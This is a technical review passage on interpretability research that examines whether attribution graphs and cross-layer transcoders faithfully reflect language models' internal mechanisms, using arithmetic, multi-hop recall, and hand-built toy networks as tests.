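Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. In the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. In the other path, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums around 92. Together, these constraints give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

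The digit-pair feature works like an entry in an addition table. The researchers explain why the network needs such features before it can represent the sum itself. A feature's input before its threshold, $h$, is a constant plus a contribution from each number, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input on both 1+4 and 2+3. If each operand contributes to the input separately, the inputs on these two problems have the same total as the inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. At least one of the latter would then be positive too, so the feature would also fire on 1+3 or 2+4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, whether the sum is represented by its own neurons or by CLT features.

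To test the two paths, the researchers reversed the "ends in 6" features in the original model. The rest of the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the last digits of these answers. Adding 9 to itself to get 18 would explain the 8, but when the researchers reversed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92.

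Both wrong answers still support the broader claim, since only the last digit changed. In the reverse test, suppressing the approximate-size features on the inputs weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path. This is good evidence for two fairly separate paths, but the graph doesn't explain why the model answers 98 in one case and 91 in the other.

It is less clear whether the model really uses something like an addition table. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues cites evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show table-like features instead. The report suggests that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict and regard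 their features as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. Suppressing a group of table-like features can't easily settle this, since it would presumably also move the number along a helix if there is one.

### How often the predictions hold

To test how reliable graphs are beyond individual cases, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. For each pair of features, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. The Spearman correlation between the two measures was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation between them. A feature's influence on the output in the graph also predicted the effect of ablating it better than the direct edges alone did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

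The 0.72 is encouraging, but it probably includes some of the direct effects that are almost certain to agree. Each ablation held three layers at their altered values, starting with the layer where the feature reads the stream. The comparison also ignored the sign of each effect.

A stricter experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the whole original model. The researchers made the same change at one token in both, with attention frozen, and measured how the residual stream changed at each later layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a similarity of 0.8, the lowest possible error is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the size of the change was roughly right and most of the error came from its direction.

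Agreement got much worse over further layers. The direction gradually drifted, and the size could be badly wrong. The researchers suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation, which prevents the local replacement model from rescaling a change that has grown too large, the way the original model can.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but they showed signs of slightly worse agreement in direction and had larger errors in size. This is probably the most discouraging result in the paper for anyone hoping that better reconstruction will eventually produce the right mechanism.

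CLTs also lost most of their clear lead over per-layer transcoders on replacement score and top-token agreement in this experiment, which is the most direct measure of mechanistic faithfulness. The two had broadly similar agreement in direction. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but errors in the largest set built up slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT's shorter paths may explain its small advantage over several layers.

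Many individual tests worked despite these figures because they were much easier to pass. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and tried several ranges of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. They say the graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level but need substantial improvement beyond that.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

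At that coarse level, the Haiku study provides the best evidence that a CLT can find a real intermediate step. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could first work out that the state is Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods.

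The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running interventions. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

They then replaced the intermediate step with "California", using features found on a second prompt that had Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas can't explain the new answer. The original model must have a representation of the state that affects which capital it names. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but their features had to be activated more strongly.

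Cross-layer features leave some doubt, because the "California" features can write to several layers. They may themselves have contributed directly to the "Sacramento" output, so that the model's later layers had less to compute. But they would still have had to combine with the request for a capital, or the model could just as well have said "California".

The joint report describes a similar two-step path in Gemma 2 2B, again alongside a shortcut, which makes the Texas step less likely to be a quirk of one CLT. CLTs can skip intermediate steps that the original model takes, so the Dallas result shows only that they sometimes find such steps. Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases from their successes, and they estimate that they got satisfying insight from graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

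### Attention, errors and silent features

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues think it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

The part that an attribution graph omits is sometimes the whole explanation for a prediction. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Attention heads find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word after it, but the graph only connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The intervention tests can't reveal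 what is missing because they freeze attention too.

Error terms cause a different problem because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this.

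Graphs normally leave out inactive features too, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about a familiar person. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features were suppressed. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", for whom the features were active. Without a second prompt to compare, they would have had to search through millions of inactive features.

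Even without these problems, researchers test only the paths they select. A pruned graph often has tens of thousands of edges, each predicting the effect of a change, but researchers test perhaps a dozen groups of features in a case study.

### Influences and programs

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a full explanation of a network should be a computational graph, a set of steps that someone could run to get the network's output. An attribution graph doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can compute the output from it without the original model. Their objection applies to the graphs they build with their own method as well as to those built from CLTs.

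Knowing how much one variable influenced another in a single case is not enough to determine how the second depends on the first in general. For example, when both inputs are 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ have the same output and the same influence from each input. But when both inputs are 0, the first function gives 0 and the second gives −1.

A transcoder's features have a known formula, so someone with the full set of weights can calculate more than the graph shows. But to run the replacement model on 36+58 instead of 36+59, they would need new attention weights and new error terms, and both come from the original model. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" in their joint report. A graph records how the model handled one sum but doesn't show how it adds numbers in general.

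A single trace can also give a distorted view of the features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT graph for GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers selected influential features and varied the starting year. One feature contributed only when the year ended in a number from 6 to 14. Another promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues had found for this task tracked the starting year much more closely. According to the joint report, the narrow features probably come from the CLT's sparse training, and graphs for many different years might give a more general picture of the circuit.

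## Tests on small networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows a language model's real mechanism, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution graph shows it. Some researchers have therefore tested transcoders on tiny networks they designed themselves, where they can compare what the transcoder learned with what the network does.

One such experiment tested an ordinary transcoder on a single layer, and another tested a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on two layers. Both had worse results than the AND gate experiment, because the wrong mechanism had a lower loss than the right one. In the AND gate experiment, the two mechanisms had the same loss, so a few more varied examples could have distinguished them.

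### Absolute values and a repeated input

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons for each number are enough:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each number in the training data is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty learned the network's own neurons almost exactly.

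Olah then replaced some training inputs with copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned what Olah calls a datapoint feature, which fires on $p$ and writes $p$, even though the network does nothing special with $p$.

This happens because memorising $p$ lowers the sparsity penalty. On $p$, the correct solution has three active features, one for each nonzero number. The tanh penalty is about $\lambda$ for each strongly active feature, so it is about $3\lambda$ for the correct solution and about $\lambda$ for a single datapoint feature. If a fraction $r$ of the inputs are copies of $p$, memorising it lowers the average penalty per input by about $2\lambda r$. A penalty that adds up activations would also favour memorisation, because with decoder directions of length 1, the three correct activations add up to 3, while one feature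 can write $p$ with an activation of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$.

Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. The formula for the saving predicts this because it depends on $\lambda r$.

A simple version of the feature is $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$. On $p$ itself, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and its output is exactly $p$. Taken alone, it does badly on most other inputs:

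| First three numbers of the input | Original layer | Datapoint feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The trained transcoder still had general features for these other inputs, but the ones for the first three numbers had rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. For example, the feature for $x_1$ could become $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$. This gives 0 on $p$ and the right answer when $x_1$ is positive and the others are zero. But on (1, 1, 0) it gives 0.5 instead of 1. If most numbers in the data are zero, such combinations are rare and the error adds little to the loss.

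Even on $p$, where the datapoint feature's output is exactly right, that output depends on the inputs in the wrong way. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer's output changes to (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature's output changes to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The original layer's Jacobian for these three numbers is the identity matrix, while the feature's has ones everywhere, so an attribution graph would credit each output to all three inputs. As with the AND gate, matching the model one layer at a time doesn't prevent this error.

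It is unclear how often this happens in language models. No single passage makes up 5% of their training text, although a stronger penalty could have the same effect with less repetition. Language models probably also memorise some passages, and Olah points out that a datapoint feature is then the correct description. Finding one in a transcoder is therefore a reason to check whether the model memorised the passage, but it doesn't prove that the transcoder is wrong. Olah presents all these results as preliminary.

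### Matching the Jacobian

Since the two mechanisms have different Jacobians, Olah tried adding the difference to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

It may seem simpler to compare the weights, but different weights can define the same layer. Reordering the neurons changes nothing, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer avoids both problems. It is a sum over the active neurons,

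$$J = \sum_{n\ \text{active}} w^{\text{out}}_n \,(w^{\text{in}}_n)^{\top},$$

and neither change affects it.

Computing the full Jacobian would be far too expensive. In a model as wide as GPT-2 small, it has about 590,000 entries for every layer and token. Olah instead picks a random vector $v$ and compares how the two layers respond to a small push in that direction. Let $D$ be the difference between the Jacobians. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

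$$\mathbb{E}_v \lVert D v \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2,$$

because the cross terms average to zero.

We can check this for the datapoint feature. On the first three numbers, $D$ has zeros on its diagonal and six other entries of size 1, so the sum of squares is 6. Let each entry of $v$ be +1 or −1 at random. Then $\lVert Dv \rVert^2$ is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is $\tfrac14 \times 12 + \tfrac34 \times 4 = 6$. A single random vector gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training steps.

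In the absolute-value network, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the general features for the three numbers in $p$ stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder could match the Jacobian without learning the mechanism. It could keep the datapoint feature for its output and use several barely active features to correct the slopes. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x_1 - 99.99)$ is only 0.01 at $x_1 = 1$, but its slope there is 100. Such features would add little to a penalty that sums activations. Olah found that the tanh penalty helped because it is closer to counting active features, and suggests that also penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian might help.

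A perfect match to the network's Jacobian may not be desirable either. Suppose a network stores one concept across ten neurons, each of which also helps to store other concepts. When the concept is active, all ten neurons are on. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the concept and nine weak ones for everything else those neurons help to represent. The weak directions are interference from superposition, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce them.

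In *Sparse Transformer*, researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer with 8,192 specialised neurons, which gives some idea of how much overlap to expect. Measured by which neurons were active together, each specialised neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 ordinary ones, but each ordinary neuron drew on about 150 specialised ones. Even a small change in one concept would therefore disturb neurons that serve many others. Nobody knows how closely a good transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian, so low Jacobian scores in large models are harder to interpret.

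### Two XORs in two layers

Olah's network has only one layer, so it can't show whether a transcoder preserves intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this with a hand-built network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

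$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. If it is the other way round, $f$ is 1. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. The residual stream has a separate direction for each of these nine values, so they can't interfere with one another.

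The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features in each layer. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and fired only when the final answer was true, as the original neuron did.

The CLT had eight features in use in the first layer and none in the second. It computed the final answer directly from the inputs. To see how this is possible, consider the feature

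$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3).$$

The CLT turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. One of its eight features was 1 when $a$ and $c$ were true and $b$ and $d$ were false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs, so it could write $e$, $g$ and $i$ at once. Four of the features worked this way, one for each combination that makes the whole expression true. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

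As in the example with $u$ and $v$, more varied data wouldn't help, because the CLT already saw every possible binary input. But an intervention exposes the error. If we erase $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ after the first layer, the original network can no longer compute $i$, but the CLT still writes it.

Skipping later layers is right when several layers build up the same feature together. The researchers suggest two ways to distinguish this from a sequence of steps. Layers that reinforce one feature should write in similar directions, but here $e$ and $i$ have separate directions. Breaking the connection between such layers also shouldn't destroy the behaviour, and here it does.

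### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The researchers trace the shortcut to how the CLT's loss charges for decoders. The penalty on a feature depends on its activation multiplied by the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with a decoder of length 1 for each, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}.$$

Adding up the lengths separately would give $N$. For 16 layers, the joined vector has length 4, while the separate lengths add up to 16. The second decoder adds 0.41 to the joined vector's length, and the sixteenth adds 0.13.

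This square root matters most for weakly active features, where the tanh in the penalty is nearly linear. For strongly active features, extra decoders add even less to the penalty. With an activation of 3, one decoder of length 1 and $c = 1$, the penalty is $\lambda \tanh(3) \approx 0.995\lambda$. With 16 such decoders, it is $\lambda\tanh(12)$, which is almost exactly $\lambda$. The other 15 decoders therefore add a total of about $0.005\lambda$, while a second feature with the same activation and one decoder would add $0.995\lambda$.

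In the Boolean network, a faithful CLT needs three active features whenever the answer is true (two for the XORs and one for the final step), while the shortcut needs only one.

TopK limits the number of active features directly, so it doesn't penalize a feature for having additional decoders. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank all the features at a token by activation multiplied by the length of the joined decoder, and keep the highest. A feature that writes to more layers has a longer joined decoder, so it is more likely to be kept.

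One objection is that shallow networks usually need many more units than deep ones to compute the same thing, which should favor a CLT that learns the real steps. The researchers reply that once a feature is active, it can write to more layers without adding much to the penalty. The size of the dictionary still limits the shortcut. With $n$ XORs instead of two, the original design needs $2n+1$ neurons, and a lookup table needs $2^n$ features just for the inputs that make the expression true. For two XORs, that is 5 neurons against 4 features, and for 20, it is 41 neurons against more than a million features.

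The Boolean network is therefore about as favourable to a shortcut as a two-step problem could be. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible in higher dimensions. Lookup tables may still be feasible in a language model for frequent phrases, which need only a few entries each.

### Signs of the same bias in language models

If CLTs move computation into early layers, their active features should be concentrated there. To test this, the researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer. They adjusted the penalties so that about 12 to 15 features were active in each layer on average. They trained the per-layer transcoders together, with one loss summed over all layers, so that both methods could use more features in some layers than in others.

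The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features throughout the model, while the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many as its later layers. The theory predicts this pattern, but there is also a harmless explanation. If several layers reinforce the same feature, a CLT should represent it once, at the earliest of those layers. The counts can't show whether a feature removes repetition or skips a step.

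The pattern looks different in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and allowed 360 active features per token across the whole model, an average of 10 per layer. Their method learned how to divide these among the layers during training.

The middle layers, which were the hardest to reconstruct, received the most features, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain both exceptions as the GPT-2 study does, by the ability of early features to write to all later layers with little extra penalty. This gives some support for a bias toward early layers, but in this model the bias competes with the need to place features where reconstruction is hard.

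The GPT-2 researchers also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with an existing CLT and with Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. They used memorised texts, prompts they wrote themselves, and ordinary sentences from the internet. They give the total as 60 prompts in the text but 45 in a caption. For each graph, they summed the positive edges from the features in each layer and calculated the share of the total that came from the earliest layers.

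With per-layer transcoders, the running total rose steadily through the model. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This is striking because the model has had only two attention layers by then to gather information from earlier words. But different teams trained the two sets of transcoders, so some of the difference may come from the training.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how much of each feature's decoder went to later layers in two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. It also measured how closely each feature's encoder matched any one neuron in the layer where the feature reads. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers examined. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However,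 a feature that several layers compute together might not resemble any single neuron either, so this evidence has the same weakness as the feature counts.

### Two explanations of one licence

Whether a CLT skips steps can change what a researcher concludes about a model. The MIT licence, a widely copied software licence, includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. The paper that reports the Boolean experiment also traces this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

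The per-layer transcoders had two important groups of features in late layers. One promoted forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other fired on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more verbs in the same form. Together they produced "sell". Most of the path to them ran through general features, such as those that recognised "and/or" or a software licence, but some words specific to this licence also connected to them directly. On this account, Gemma uses its ordinary knowledge of language and adds a small memorised correction.

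The CLT also had a feature for "sell" and another that fired on the commas in this particular list. Both drew mainly on features in the first two layers, which either identified single words or fired on everything. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the present-tense features. If the CLT's description is accurate, Gemma has simply memorised the passage.

They then tested whether the present-tense features were general. A language model wrote 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and 20 that did not. The features fired at the expected places in 11 of the first group and none of the second. When the researchers pushed the features in the negative direction, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence they made up, the same change moved Gemma's predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

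Since they made these changes in the original model, this is decent evidence that Gemma represents verb form in a general way. It is weaker evidence that Gemma uses this representation when it reproduces the MIT licence, because altering activations along a direction can change an answer that didn't depend on that direction before.

Nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma or GPT-2, so we can't check which replacement model is right. The researchers accept that Gemma may use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders show intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't perform. They also mention that CLTs tend to fail on memorised sequences, but can't explain why. Memorised text should be the easiest case for a method that favours lookup tables, so the theory is probably incomplete.

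One reader objected that the licence example only shows a CLT missing one middle-layer feature. The researchers answered that this was their point, since the loss rewards solutions that leave such features out. They are right about the loss, but one example can't show how often CLTs leave these features out. They don't always do so, since a CLT did find the Texas step between Dallas and Austin.

### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

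A more basic objection is that a CLT may be good enough if it gives the right answer on every input. One commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested running the Boolean network on numbers other than +1 and −1.

That test might not reveal the shortcut. Consider a handwritten version with four features, one for each combination that makes the expression true:

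$$i' = \sum \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big).$$

When every input lies between −1 and 1, $|a-b|$ and $|c-d|$ are at most 2. The original then gives a positive answer only if both are greater than 1, and that answer is $|a-b| + |c-d| - 3$. The shortcut gives the same number. The two disagree only when an input is outside this range, such as at $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, where the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. The trained CLT has different weights, so it might fail sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

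The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than agreement on unfamiliar inputs. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and comparing their outputs would never show that their methods differ.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the explanation is for. Either version is enough to predict the network's answers, but someone who wants to change or monitor the network needs to know which values it depends on. The shortcut wrongly implies that erasing $e$ would leave the final answer intact. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether a model solves a maths problem in stages or has memorised the answer can't find out from a CLT that turns stages into lookup tables.

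### Attempts at a repair

The researchers think the most promising remedy is to change the sparsity penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoders for each layer, instead of measuring the length of the joined decoder. The penalty for writing to $N$ layers would then grow with $N$ rather than $\sqrt{N}$. They had not trained a CLT this way. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. The decoder lengths also varied more, which made the coefficient inside the tanh harder to set.

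The tanh may explain why so little changed. If the sum of the lengths goes inside it, a strongly active feature still can't cost more than $\lambda$. In the earlier example with 16 decoders and an activation of 3, the change replaces $\tanh(12)$ with $\tanh(48)$, and both are essentially 1. To charge for every write, each layer would need its own tanh:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert w^{\ell} \rVert\, a\big).$$

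Sixteen strong writes would then add about $16\lambda$ to the loss. In the example with $u$ and $v$, this would remove the shortcut's advantage, but only by making its loss about equal to that of the correct mechanism. It would also penalise features that several layers really share, and handling those was the main reason to use a CLT. The Qwen trial was informal and measured only the spread of features, so it doesn't rule out some benefit to faithfulness.

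Another proposal is to limit how many layers a feature can write to. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 sets of decoders, while a limit of five layers per feature would reduce this to about 400. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had already raised the idea in their joint report as a way to save computing power. The limit would prevent long jumps, such as one from the first layer to the last. But it would not have helped in the Boolean network, because the two steps there are in neighbouring layers. A CLT could still skip steps within any span of five layers.

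Lindsey and colleagues also tried a more efficient design in which features share the decoders that write to a given layer, and each feature's activation can grow as later layers add to it. This might involve later layers more, since they can contribute to a feature instead of only receiving what an earlier layer wrote. On GPT-2, the design performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, and adding a skip path made it perform as well as CLTs. However, the comparison used replacement scores, which don't test the mechanism.

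A third option is to discourage CLTs from using many more features in some layers than in others. However, a layer that computes little might then need spurious features to make up its share. Zhuo and colleagues provide a partial test, because one of their comparison models was a CLT with exactly 10 active features in every layer. Fixing the number removes some of the incentive to skip steps, since there is no benefit to leaving a later layer's features unused.

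| CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, 360 active features | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free division among layers | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Ten features in every layer | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

The equal division did slightly worse on all three measures. That would be worth accepting if it makes CLTs more faithful, but the comparison doesn't show whether it does. A researcher who relied only on these scores would choose the free division even if the equal division were more faithful.

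Olah's Jacobian penalty might also work for CLTs. In the Boolean network, the second layer's output should respond to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, but in the CLT it responds only to $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. A penalty that compared how the two outputs respond to the second layer's own input would detect this mismatch, though Olah's experiment covered only one layer.

The researchers also suggest rewarding features that track the activity of the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests something similar on per-layer transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Training started from encoders copied from neurons, with an added loss that pulled each feature's weights towards a combination of up to four neurons. This raised the Jacobian's similarity to the original's only from 0.225 to 0.232. Starting from the copied neurons without the added loss did slightly better, at 0.238.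 The added loss also made reconstruction a little worse. Pulling features towards neurons doesn't seem to be enough, at least in this form.

None of these trials used a network whose circuit the researchers already knew. *Sparse Transformer* may offer a middle ground between hand-built networks and ordinary language models, because it learned from real text but has specialised neurons that people can mostly interpret. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. The researchers switched neurons off and found that 11 were enough to recover 95% of this probability. Some recognise words such as "something", some respond to the character's hunger, and others in later layers promote "eat". Forcing a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely. The researchers found circuits of similar size for most of the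 15 other prompts they tried.

The circuits are imperfect ground truth because the researchers had to infer them from experiments. But anyone with a proposed repair could test it by training one CLT on this model with the repair and one without, then checking whether each preserves the hunger step.

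## Comparing replacement features with the model's own neurons

A transcoder's features can be compared with a layer's weights even when the network's circuit is unknown, as it usually is. If the transcoder has captured how the layer works, its features should correspond to something in those weights. In Olah's absolute-value network, the transcoder at first learned the network's own neurons almost exactly, and the datapoint feature stood out because it matched none of them.

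In a language model, a faithful feature may not match a single neuron. If superposition spreads a concept over many neurons, the feature should match a combination of them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski looked for both kinds of match in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They conclude that most of what these transcoders get right about the MLP comes from features that copy single neurons.

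### Features that copy neurons

All of these models have gated MLPs, where each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, and has the activation $a = \sigma(g)\,u$. A transcoder feature reads only one direction, so the comparison needs a single input direction for the neuron. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and the derivative of the activation is roughly

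$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3, it points along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$, and the activation is negative. The researchers therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation, much as Cammarata does with "poles".

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold with those of the same neuron. The threshold is 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others. In most of the transcoders, these features form a distinct cluster.

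A feature whose decoder closely matches a neuron's can still fire at different times from the neuron if their encoders differ. In a sample of such features, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly whether the feature would fire when the encoder similarity was above 0.85. When the similarity was between 0.3 and 0.5, the prediction was only a little better than guessing.

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The following figures are for Google DeepMind's sparser Gemma 3 transcoders, two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

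| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The dictionary share rises partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionaries all have 262,000 features. The activation share depends heavily on the threshold and the transcoder. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, it ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and exceeds 50% in seven of them.

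Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%. In the first third, they never exceeded 33%. This may be because neurons in early layers are more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

A neuron feature is an imperfect copy of its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts.

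### What the other features contribute

A feature that matches no single neuron could still describe the layer correctly, so the researchers also compared Jacobians. An active feature's part of the transcoder's Jacobian is $d_j e_j^{\top}$, its decoder direction times its encoder direction. The full Jacobian is the sum of these parts, so we can also compute one for any group of features. To compare it with the MLP's Jacobian, the researchers treated both matrices as long lists of numbers and took their cosine similarity:

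$$\cos(J, \hat J) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\,\hat J_{ij}}{\lVert J \rVert_F\,\lVert \hat J \rVert_F}.$$

They took this measure from 2025 work by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues on sparse mixtures of linear transforms, an alternative to transcoders. The measure is close to Olah's training penalty, but it does not depend on the overall scale of the two matrices. For the AND gate with both inputs on, the layer's Jacobian is (1, 1) and the wrong transcoder's is (2, 0), so the alignment is about 0.71 instead of 1.

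In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both had an alignment of about 0.3, while all the other features together had only about 0.05. The square of the alignment is the share of the MLP's Jacobian that a group of features can account for with the best possible rescaling, which is about 9% for the neuron features and about 0.25% for the rest.

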